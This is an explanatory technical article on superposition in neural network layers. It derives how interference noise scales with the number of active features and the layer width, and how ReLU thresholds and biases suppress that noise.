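# Feature benefit and interference noise when a network packs features into a fixed width

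## Features as directions in a layer of fixed width

A layer of a neural network holds its working state as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each of the layer's d dimensions. The network's designers fix d before training begins. The vector can carry information about many separate properties of the input, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Researchers who study the insides of networks call these properties *features*, and each feature has a direction in the layer's space. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, with the values still recoverable. The extra features can improve the network's output, but the overlap adds noise when the other features are read.

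The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which introduced the subject's standard model: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the neuron definition in mind and conceded that it is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the broadest definition, in which a feature is a function from the input text to a number and exists whether or not any network represents it. The arithmetic that follows requires only that a feature be a property the network represents, with a value xᵢ that is zero when the property is absent.

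A *feature direction* wᵢ is the vector that goes into the layer's state, scaled by xᵢ, when feature i is active. With n features the state is a weighted sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx

Here x lists the n feature values, and W is a d × n matrix whose columns are the feature directions. If "in French" has the value 1, "mentions a dog" has the value 0.5 and every other feature is 0, then h is the French direction plus half the dog direction.

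The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that real networks roughly follow this formula. Its best-known early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text; only the step from feature values to h is a plain sum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites exceptions such as concepts that occupy several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves.

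### The residual stream

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the vector of most interest is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the model starts from an embedding vector of width d. Every layer reads the current vector through a linear projection and adds its output, a vector of the same width, back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Demand for room in the stream is high because a layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to it.

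Widths run from hundreds to tens of thousands. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 for GPT-3, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a page of architecture notes, gives 7,168 for the 2026 model of that name. Some recent models have several streams of width d instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this design, called "hyper-connections", and *Motif 3* (2026) reports a model with four streams. Each layer still takes in one vector of width d, a weighted mixture of the streams, so the arithmetic of overlap still applies to that vector. It applies less directly to the combined streams, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume one stream.

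### How many directions fit

The *overlap* of two feature directions is their inner product. When it is zero, the directions are orthogonal, and a *reader* (any later component that extracts a feature from h) can measure one feature without picking up anything from the other. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a layer of width d can hold at most d strictly orthogonal features.

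Tolerating a little overlap changes the count enormously. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions exist in high-dimensional spaces. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) contains a short proof. Build M vectors by flipping coins: set every coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d at random, which makes each vector's length exactly 1. The overlap of any two is then a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d, and most of them cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such sums, puts the chance that the overlap exceeds ξ in size at no more than 2·exp(−dξ²/2). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that even one pair exceeds ξ is below M²·exp(−dξ²/2). If

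d ≥ 6·ln(2M)/ξ²

this chance is at most 1/(8M). Since that is less than 1, some set of M directions with every overlap within ξ must exist.

Solving the condition for M gives a guarantee of ½·exp(dξ²/6) directions. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 77,000 directions at width 7,168 and about 390 million at width 12,288. The bound is loose at small widths. At width 768, it guarantees fewer than two directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. Luisto searched by simulation and found 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no overlap larger than 0.082. Small overlaps do not require careful design. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), two random directions typically overlap by an amount on the order of 1/√d, which is about 0.012 at width 7,168.

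The count concerns only pairs of directions, but h is a sum of many, so a layer does not necessarily have room for practically any number of features. With the 8,000 directions at width 768, one active feature with value 1 disturbs the reading of any other feature by at most 0.082. Twelve such features disturb it by 0.98 if their overlaps are all that large and have the same sign, which makes an absent feature almost indistinguishable from a present one.

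Garg and colleagues generalize this concern. If at most k features are active and their values are at most 1, overlaps below ε/k are enough to keep the total disturbance below ε. Putting ξ = ε/k into the condition above gives a width of 6k²·ln(2n)/ε². Doubling n, the number of features the layer might have to hold, adds very little to the required width, while doubling k, the number active together, multiplies it by four. This is a worst-case calculation. Overlaps of mixed sign partly cancel, so the typical noise is smaller and grows only as the square root of k/d. Still, the number of features active at once is a separate constraint that counting the available directions does not capture.

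### The toy model and its loss

Elhage and colleagues studied the problem in a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial data with two properties they expected real features to have.

*Sparsity* means that most features are absent from most inputs. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. The *firing probability* p is the chance that a feature is active on a given input, so sparse features have a small p. If n features share the same p, an input has k = np active features on average. With 8,000 features that each fire on one in a thousand inputs, that average is eight. In the artificial data, each xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper calls this choice of distribution arbitrary.

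Features also differ in *importance*. A detector for floppy ears is worth a lot to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, and other features barely change its accuracy. The model expresses this as a weight Iᵢ on the squared error in each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over all features and all inputs, and x′ᵢ is the model's estimate of xᵢ. An error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss when the feature's importance is 1, and 0.004 when its importance is 0.1.

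The network has to squeeze the n values through d dimensions and reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses n feature values into the d numbers of h. Its transpose Wᵀ takes the inner product of h with each feature direction, which gives one reading per feature. Using the transpose instead of a separately trained decoder makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The readings would match the feature values exactly if WᵀW were the n-by-n identity matrix, but WᵀW has rank at most d, so it cannot be the identity when there are more features than dimensions.

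The bias b adds a constant to each reading. For a feature the network has dropped, a positive bias can set the output to the feature's average value, which is a better guess than zero. For a feature the network has kept, a negative bias can push small spurious readings below zero, and the ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. An inner product followed by a bias and a ReLU makes a *threshold reader*, which has the same form as a neuron in an ordinary ReLU layer. Training adjusts W and b to minimise L. The trained network represents more than d features if it has the ReLU and the data is sparse enough, but without the ReLU it represents only the d most important ones.

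The model is trained only to copy features, whereas a layer in a real network also computes new ones from them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones.

### Signal and interference

Substituting the weighted sum for h in the reading of feature i gives the formula on which the whole subject rests:

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ, summed over all j other than i

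The term ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ is the signal, which equals xᵢ when the direction has length 1. The sum is the *interference*, or crosstalk, that other active features add to this reading because their directions overlap with wᵢ. A feature with value zero contributes nothing, however large its overlap, which is why sparsity helps. Feature values in the toy model are never negative, so the sign of the overlap determines whether a feature raises or lowers the reading.

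Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the formula at work. Shi and colleagues use this case, and the arrangement also turns up in trained toy models. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Every pair overlaps by −½. With the bias at zero, four inputs give these results:

| Feature values x₁, x₂, x₃ | h | Readings wᵢ·h | After the ReLU |
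|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0 | (0.5, 0.52) | 0.5, 0.2, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | (0.4, 0) | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative and affects only absent features, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is exact. When two are active, each lowers the other's output, so the right features appear but their values are too small.

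When all three features are active at 0.8, their directions cancel and h is zero. An input with no active features also gives zero, so no reader, however complex, can distinguish the two inputs from h. The unequal values in the last row give the same h as a single feature at 0.4, because adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that these three directions are as far apart as the plane allows, but that good spacing does not guarantee distinct sums.

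How much the failures matter depends on how often they happen. If each of the three features fires independently on one input in a hundred, inputs with exactly one active feature are 99 times as common as inputs with exactly two, and all three fire together on one input in a million. If each fires independently on half the inputs, all three fire together on one input in eight.

### Superposition is not rotation

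Interpretability researchers often first encountered superposition through *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Polysemanticity is distinct from superposition. A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's vector, and whether it responds to one feature or several depends on how the feature directions align with the coordinate axes.

If two features in a plane lie along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. If we rotate both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features, and someone who looked only at neurons might report superposition. But the overlap is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so taking the inner product of the activations with either direction recovers its feature perfectly. Rotating both directions together doesn't change their inner product, so it can neither create interference nor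 remove it. The axes hardly matter in the residual stream, because rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change what the model does, as Elhage and colleagues observed in 2021.

For this reason, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other in the set and some decoder can still recover every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The rotated pair is not in superposition because its directions don't overlap. The three directions at 120° are in superposition only if the features fire together rarely enough for a decoder to recover their values to within that tolerance.

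Representing one more feature lowers the loss by an amount that depends on how important the feature is and how often it fires. Once the layer has no orthogonal directions left, the new feature's direction must overlap with those of other features, and every time it fires it adds interference to their readings.

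## Why interference grows as the square root of active features over width

When k features of value 1 are active in a layer of width d, reading any other feature typically picks up interference of size √(k/d). This is because random directions overlap by about 1/√d, and k overlaps with random signs add up to about √k times the size of one. The signal from an active feature has size 1, so √(k/d) is also the ratio of noise to signal.

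### The overlap of two random directions

Suppose wᵢ and wⱼ are vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating the space doesn't change inner products, so we can rotate it until wᵢ is (1, 0, …, 0). The overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is then the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so the mean overlap is 0. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is therefore 1/d, and the typical size of an overlap is 1/√d.

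At width 4096, the typical overlap between two random directions is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts them about 0.9 degrees from a right angle. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) states that the squared overlap at width d follows a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d−1)/2, whose mean is 1/d. At width 4096, about 95% of pairs have an overlap below 0.031 in absolute value.

### Adding up k overlaps

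Suppose feature i is absent and k other features are active, all with value 1. The reading of feature i is then pure interference, a sum of k overlaps. With two active features whose overlaps are a and b, the squared interference is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The terms a² and b² each average 1/d. The term 2ab averages zero because the signs of a and b are independent, so positive and negative products cancel out. With k overlaps, the k squares each average 1/d and the cross terms all average zero. The mean squared interference is therefore k/d, and the typical size of the interference is √(k/d).

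A random walk obeys the same arithmetic. Someone who takes 50 equal steps, each to the left or right at random, typically ends up about seven steps from the start, since √50 is about 7.1. Seven overlaps of 0.016 make 0.11. If all 50 steps go the same way, the distance is 50 steps and the interference is 0.78. At width 4096 the two cases compare as follows:

| Active features k | Typical noise with random signs, √(k/d) | Total if every overlap has the same sign, k/√d |
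|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.56 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 6.25 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 64 |

With random signs, the noise is as large as the signal only when the number of active features equals the layer's width. If the signs align, this happens at just 64 active features, the square root of the width. Because random-sign noise grows as the square root of active features over width, halving it requires four times the width or a quarter as many active features.

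Feature values other than 1 scale the terms of the sum. Each active feature contributes its value times an overlap, so the variance becomes the sum of the squared values divided by d, and the typical noise is

√(mean of x²) × √(k/d)

where the mean runs over the active features. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, active values are uniform between 0 and 1. Their mean square is 1/3, so the noise with 50 active features at width 4096 is 0.064 instead of 0.11. The signal has shrunk more, to an average of 0.5, and the ratio of noise to average signal has gone up from 0.11 to 0.13. This is general. A mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, so any spread in the values makes the noise larger relative to an average signal.

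### The exact law for Gaussian directions

The argument so far gives the typical size of the noise but not its full distribution. For one model of the directions, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, give the exact joint distribution of all n readings. They draw every coordinate of every direction independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the lengths are close to 1 without being exactly 1. They then activate k features at random, each with value 1. Let H stand for ‖h‖²/k, the squared length of the layer's vector divided by the number of active features. The readings are distributed as

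inactive feature: √(kH/d) · W

active feature: H + √(kH/d) · (Z − Z̄)

Each feature has its own W and Z, all independent standard normal variables, and Z̄ is the average of the k values of Z.

An inactive direction plays no part in forming h, so it is independent of h. Since the direction is Gaussian, its inner product with a fixed h is normal with variance ‖h‖²/d = kH/d. An active direction helps form h, and by symmetry it equals h/k plus a remainder independent of h. The h/k part contributes ‖h‖²/k = H to the reading, and the remainder contributes normal noise. The k active directions sum to h, so their remainders must sum to zero, which is why Z̄ is subtracted.

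Averaged over h, an inactive feature's reading has mean 0 and variance k/d, while an active feature's reading has mean 1 and variance (k+1)/d. The active reading is noisier, even though only k − 1 other features can interfere with it, because the feature's own squared length multiplies the signal and varies from one Gaussian direction to the next. This variation adds 2/d to the (k−1)/d contributed by the other features. If every direction had length exactly 1, the variance would be (k−1)/d. The difference in noise between active and inactive features is slight. With k = 50 and d = 4096, the typical noise is 0.1105 for an inactive feature and 0.1116 for an active one.

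Two active readings are also slightly correlated, with covariance 1/d, because the overlap between their directions contributes to both. All n readings share the factor H, so they become noisier together on an input where h is long. At width 4096, H typically differs from 1 by only about 2%, so for most purposes one can treat the inactive readings as independent normal variables with variance k/d.

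The variance k/d doesn't require Gaussian coordinates. Setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip gives the same variance. Rare large errors are more sensitive to the choice of distribution because they depend on its tails. Li and colleagues prove that, for a reader that checks whether two features are both present, a broad class of coordinate distributions gives the same leading exponent in the probability of a false alarm. They have no such result for the joint distribution of all the readings, which relies on properties specific to Gaussian vectors.

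### Fixed directions and changing inputs

A trained network doesn't draw new directions for each input. Its directions are fixed, and what changes is the set of active features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, put the randomness there. In their model W is any fixed matrix, and each feature independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The interference in the reading of feature i then has

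mean p · Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

variance p(1−p) · Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

with both sums over all j other than i. The mean is a constant for each feature, and a reader can subtract it with its bias. The variance is what remains as noise. If squared overlaps average 1/d, their sum over n features is about n/d, and the variance is about pn/d. Since pn is the average number of active features k, this is k/d again.

So the rule holds without random directions, provided the features fire independently and the squared overlaps are of the usual size. Alignment also has a different effect in this version. Suppose that at width 4096 all the other directions overlap wᵢ by +1/64, and 50 features are active on average. The interference averages 0.78, the aligned figure from the table, but varies by only about 0.11 from one input to the next. A fixed bias can cancel that average, but it can't cancel the effect of alignment that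 changes with the input.

### The least possible overlap

The noise now depends on the sum of squared overlaps, and a careful arrangement of directions might make that sum smaller than chance does. The Welch bound, named after a 1974 paper by L. Welch on correlations between signals, limits how much smaller it can be. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, with n at least d,

Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n(n−d)/d

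where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Shi and colleagues give the standard proof, which uses the matrix WᵀW. Its entries are the inner products of all the directions, with n ones down the diagonal.

1. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. They add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is n.
2. At most d of them differ from zero, because the directions live in only d dimensions.
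3. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When at most d numbers have a fixed total n, the sum of their squares is smallest if all d equal n/d, and it is then n²/d.
4. The diagonal accounts for n of this sum. The overlaps between different features make up the rest, which is at least n²/d − n, or n(n−d)/d.

Sets of directions that reach the minimum are called *tight frames* and are defined by WWᵀ = (n/d)·I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that the squared inner products of any unit vector with all n directions sum to n/d, so no part of the space is more crowded than another. The three directions at 120° from the previous section form a tight frame. Their six ordered pairs each have a squared overlap of ¼, for a total of 1.5, which matches the bound of 3 × 1/2 for n = 3 and d = 2.

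The overlaps in a tight frame need not be equal. In Shi and colleagues' example of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81, yet the total meets the bound of 7.5 exactly. Tight frames whose overlaps all have the same size are called equiangular. They also make the largest overlap as small as possible, at √((n−d)/(d(n−1))).

Dividing the Welch bound by the n(n−1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average squared overlap:

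(n−d)/(d(n−1))

For random directions the average squared overlap is 1/d, so the best arrangement multiplies the variance by (n−d)/(n−1). At n = d the factor is zero because the directions can be orthogonal. With twice as many features as dimensions, the best arrangement reduces the typical noise by 29%. The reduction is 5% with ten times as many and 0.5% with a hundred times as many. In the heavily crowded layers where superposition matters most, improving on random directions barely lowers the average squared overlap. A network can still benefit from which pairs of features have the larger overlaps, or from the signs of those overlaps.

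Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use the corrected factor to predict the loss of trained toy models. Their formula for the variance of the interference is

k · (mean of x²) · (n−d)/(d(n−1))

which assumes that training arrives at something close to a tight frame. They tested it with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. The predicted losses followed the measured ones across widths, and were slightly too high once the network was wide enough to represent every feature. One simplification is that they treat the interference as Gaussian, which by their own account overestimates how much noise gets past the ReLU. The average overlap in their trained networks was close to −1/(n−1), the lowest value possible. That is about −0.0001 for 10,000 features, far too small to matter beside overlaps of order 1/√d.

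### Where the number of features enters

The typical noise, √(k/d), does not depend directly on the total number of features n. Absent features add nothing to h, so a layer can have directions for a million more of them without making any existing reading noisier. Extra features raise the typical noise only by raising k. For example, if each of 10,000 new features fires on one input in a thousand, they add ten active features to the average input. At width 4096, going from an average of 50 active features to 60 raises the noise from 0.110 to 0.121.

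The largest overlap does depend on the number of features, but it grows only slowly with n because large overlaps are exponentially rare. For a given direction and n random others, it is about √(2·ln(n)/d). In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and a feature's largest overlap averages about 0.15, close to the formula's 0.16. Their paper's approximation, √(ln(n)/d), gives 0.11, which is too low. From the exact distribution, they calculate that even with ten trillion features, the average largest overlap drops below 0.1 once the width reaches about 6,000.

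The largest reading among inactive features grows slowly with their number, n, while the typical size stays the same. At width 4096 with 50 features active, the typical size is 0.11. On average, one reading in a million exceeds 4.75 times that, so the largest of a million will be around 0.53. The largest of a billion will be around 0.66. The number of inactive features therefore hardly matters if each reading only has to be right on average, but if all of them have to be right at once, the network has to allow for noise about √(2·ln n) times the typical size.

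### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed random signs, independent activity, comparable values and directions spread evenly through the space, and how badly the rule fails depends on which assumption is violated. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, therefore calls √(k/d) an average benchmark for random directions, not a guarantee for every set of directions a network learns.

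The square-root growth assumes that the overlaps have random signs and so average zero. If the overlaps with the k active features average m instead, the interference shifts by km. Even a small m matters, because the shift grows with k and the noise only with √k. At width 4096, an average overlap of 0.005 is a third of the typical size, but over 50 active features it adds up to 0.25, more than twice the noise.

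The interference terms almost never all have the same sign by chance, since 50 random signs all agree about twice in 10¹⁵ tries. They can all agree, however, if an input activates only features whose directions have positive overlap with wᵢ. Li and colleagues analyse an adversary who knows the directions and picks the active features, and the interference then grows in proportion to k. Such an adversary can also pick the features with the largest overlaps. Among a million random directions at width 4096, the 50 that overlap most with a given direction do so by about 0.065 on average, and together they contribute about 3.2, three times the signal. The k² in the previous section's width condition allows for such worst cases.

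**Independent activity.** Features that fire together don't add noise if their overlaps with wᵢ still have random signs. They do if those overlaps share a sign. Suppose features fire in groups of g and each group has a common sign. There are k/g groups, each contributing g/√d, and the typical noise is

√(k/g) · g/√d = √(gk/d)

With 50 active features in groups of five, the noise at width 4096 is 0.25 instead of 0.11. If the overlaps within a group have opposite signs, they cancel, and the noise falls below √(k/d).

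The number of active features can also vary from input to input. The variance averaged over inputs is still the average k divided by d, but inputs with more active features have more noise. An input with 200 active features has twice the noise of one with 50.

The square-root rule assumes that active features have comparable values. The noise depends on squared values, so a few strong features can dominate it. If 49 active features have value 1 and one has value 10, the squares sum to 149 and the typical noise at width 4096 is 0.19. The strong feature alone accounts for two thirds of the variance. Because much of the interference then comes from a single overlap, its distribution across inputs is no longer close to Gaussian.

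Interference affects weak features most. A feature with value 0.1 is smaller than the noise from 50 active features of value 1, even though a feature with value 1 stands out clearly from it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to recover features and their values from a layer's vectors, while raising the standard deviation of each feature's values in their benchmark from 0.5 to 10. At the high end, every type of autoencoder they tried became worse at detecting which features were active. They attribute the drop to weak activations that are hard to tell apart from interference.

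The square-root rule assumes that the directions spread evenly through the space. If they crowd into part of it, the number of dimensions in that part replaces d. Random directions confined to 1,024 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions overlap by 1/32 instead of 1/64, and the noise with 50 active features doubles to 0.22.

When the unevenness is milder, the noise differs from feature to feature. Guo and colleagues assign each feature a share hᵢ of the width, with the shares adding up to d. When n is much larger than d and the unevenness is weak, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others sum to about 1/hᵢ. If all features are equally likely to fire, the variance of its interference is then k/(n·hᵢ), which equals k/d when every feature has an equal share of d/n. A feature with twice the equal share has half the variance, which lowers its noise at k = 50 from 0.11 to 0.08. Because the total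 width is fixed, this leaves less width for other features.

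## How a threshold and a bias remove interference

A reader that takes only an inner product passes on all the interference in its reading. Most of the resulting error comes from absent features, because there are so many of them. Suppose a layer of width 4096 holds 100,000 features, with 50 active at value 1. Each of the 99,950 absent features gets a spurious reading of typical size √(k/d) = 0.11, and the squares of these readings add up to about 1,220. If every feature has importance 1, a reader that always outputs zero has a much lower total squared error of 50, all from missing the active features. A threshold reader, which adds a bias and then sets negative results to zero, removes nearly all of the noise on absent features.

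### Noise on absent features

The ReLU alone removes negative interference. Suppose a layer with one dimension holds two features in opposite directions, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. If feature 1 has value 0.8 and feature 2 is absent, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU keeps the 0.8 and turns −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. A linear reader would output −0.8 for feature 2, a squared error of 0.64. Shrinking both directions would reduce that error, but it would also shrink the reading for feature 1 below its true value. If the two features are independent, equally important and equally common, a linear network that stores them in opposite directions can at best match the loss from dropping one of them.

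A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues say this is why their trained networks tend to have negative overlaps between features.

The overlaps in a crowded layer can't all be negative. In d dimensions, at most d + 1 directions can have negative overlaps with one another, and at most 2d can avoid positive overlaps. When directions are random, about half of the absent features get positive readings, which the ReLU lets through.

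A negative bias deals with most of these. With a bias of −0.2, a spurious reading of 0.15 becomes −0.05, and the ReLU erases it. A spurious reading of 0.25 survives, but only as 0.05. Because large interference is rare, even a modest bias removes most of the squared error. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the 99,950 absent features contribute these totals:

| Reader | Share of squared interference that remains | Total squared error |
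|---|---|---|
| Inner product only | 100% | 1,220 |
| ReLU, bias 0 | 50% | 610 |
| ReLU, bias −0.11 | 7.5% | 92 |
| ReLU, bias −0.22 | 0.58% | 7.0 |
| ReLU, bias −0.33 | 0.02% | 0.25 |

The biases in the table are one, two and three times the typical noise. Without a bias, the error on absent features is still twelve times the benefit from the 50 active features.

The bias also lowers the output of active features. With a bias of −0.2, a feature with value 1 comes out at 0.8, and multiplying the output by 1.25 restores it. In general, a reader that subtracts θ has to multiply by 1/(1 − θ). The network can build this factor into its weights, because scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number α scales its output by α. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that in the toy model this means multiplying W by √α and b by α. Elhage and colleagues saw the same adjustment in networks that had arranged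 five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The biases were slightly negative, and the networks had rescaled the feature directions to compensate.

A construction by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, shows negative interference, bias and rescaling working together without any error. They place n yes-or-no features at equal spacing on a circle in two dimensions and assume that exactly one is active at a time. The squared length of each direction and the bias are

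‖w‖² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), b = −‖w‖²·cos(2π/n)

For five features, the squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. The bias lowers the active feature's reading from 1.447 to 1 and its two neighbours' readings from 0.447 to 0. The other two readings are already negative. The same formulas work for 100 features, but the squared length is then 507 and the bias −506. The correct answer of 1 is then a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight disturbance of the vector causes a large error.

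Trained networks show similar biases. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained large autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on sparse data in which no feature was special. They found that the loss depended on the weights only through their large-scale statistics. According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the learned biases in this and related work are close to the same small negative number for all features. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found that large input weights and negative biases were most common in early layers, though they caution that superposition might not be the cause.

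### Noise on active features

The reading of an active feature is 1 plus interference. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the interference, but the rescaling needed to restore the feature's value to 1 amplifies it. With a bias of −0.5, the reader has to double its output, so interference of 0.11 becomes 0.22. A ReLU can set an absent feature to exactly the right value because that value is zero, but it can't correct an active feature this way.

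A bias can't change the order of readings either. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, write the rule for a reading s and a cutoff τ of at least zero:

ReLU(s + b) > τ exactly when s > τ − b

Changing b moves the cutoff, but if interference makes the reading higher for an input without the feature than for one with it, no choice of b will put the two readings in the right order.

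They tested this in small networks that held 16 features in four dimensions, with two of the features in opposite directions. After training each network to report the features, they trained it to stop reporting one of the opposite pair. They measured detection as the chance that a random input with that feature gets a higher output than a random input without it. This chance fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.815, so the signal had remained below the threshold. The noise also remained, and at a cutoff with a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained the feature.

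As with the three directions at 120°, some errors are unavoidable however the features are read, because different inputs can produce the same vector. In an example from Samanta and colleagues, one feature alone at 0.3 produces the same vector as that feature at 0.6 together with the feature in the opposite direction at 0.3.

### Yes-or-no features

If a feature is either absent or present with value 1, a reader can report it as present whenever its reading exceeds a threshold θ. Interference then causes an error only if it moves the reading across θ. A false alarm requires interference to raise an absent feature's reading by at least θ, and a miss requires it to lower an active feature's reading by at least 1 − θ.

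Let Q(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With noise of typical size √(k/d), the expected numbers of errors on one input are

false alarms: (n − k)·Q(θ√(d/k))

misses: k·Q((1 − θ)√(d/k))

These expectations hold even though the readings are slightly correlated, because averages add whether or not the terms are independent. For n = 100,000, d = 4096 and k = 50, they give:

| Threshold θ | False alarms per input | Misses per input | Total |
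|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.7 | less than 0.00001 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.00015 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 | 0.00001 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

At θ = 0.5, an error of either kind requires noise 4.5 times its typical size, which happens about three times in a million. Nearly all the errors are false alarms, because there are 99,950 opportunities for a false alarm and only 50 for a miss. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 100. Misses become about 50 times as common, but the expected number of errors per input still falls from 0.30 to 0.01. At least 99% of inputs then have no error in any of the 100,000 readings.

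The best threshold is the point where raising θ a little further would add as many misses as it removed false alarms. There, the two normal curves, each weighted by its number of features, have the same height:

(n − k)·exp(−θ²d/2k) = k·exp(−(1 − θ)²d/2k)

Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives

θ = ½ + (k/d)·ln((n − k)/k)

The best threshold is one half only if active and absent features are equal in number. In the example, absent features outnumber active ones by 1,999 to 1, and the best threshold is 0.593. The shift also depends on the noise, since any threshold well inside the gap works when there is very little noise, and on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, k inside the logarithm becomes 100k, and the best threshold drops to 0.537.

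### The width needed to read every feature correctly

Reading all n features correctly at once requires the largest noise on any absent feature to stay below θ, and the largest downward noise on any active feature to stay below 1 − θ. The largest of N independent standard normal variables is about √(2·ln N), so the two conditions are

√(k/d)·√(2·ln(n − k)) < θ

√(k/d)·√(2·ln k) < 1 − θ

With the threshold at the midpoint, θ = ½, the condition on absent features is the harder one to meet. Squaring it gives

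d > 8k·ln(n − k)

If θ is free, adding the two conditions removes it:

d > k·(√(2·ln k) + √(2·ln(n − k)))²

The best threshold divides the distance between 0 and 1 in proportion to the two square roots. Either way, the width has to grow like k·ln n, where k is the number of active features and n is the total number of features. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the width needed, while squaring n at most doubles it.

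Li and colleagues prove both formulas for random Gaussian directions, as the simplest case of a theorem about computing with superposed features. Each formula gives a sharp limit when k and n/k are both large. A network slightly wider than the limit almost always reads every feature correctly, and one slightly narrower almost always makes an error. The second formula also limits any method that sets each reader's weights and threshold from its own feature's direction alone. Below this width, the expected number of errors grows without bound.

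The better threshold reduces the required width by the largest factor when ln k is small compared with ln n. The midpoint threshold then needs a width approaching 8k·ln n, four times the 2k·ln n that the better threshold approaches. When active features are a larger share of the total, preventing misses takes nearly as much margin as preventing false alarms, so the reduction is smaller. With n = k⁴, the midpoint needs 32k·ln k and the better threshold needs 18k·ln k. In the example with 100,000 features and 50 active, the widths are about 4,600 and 2,900.

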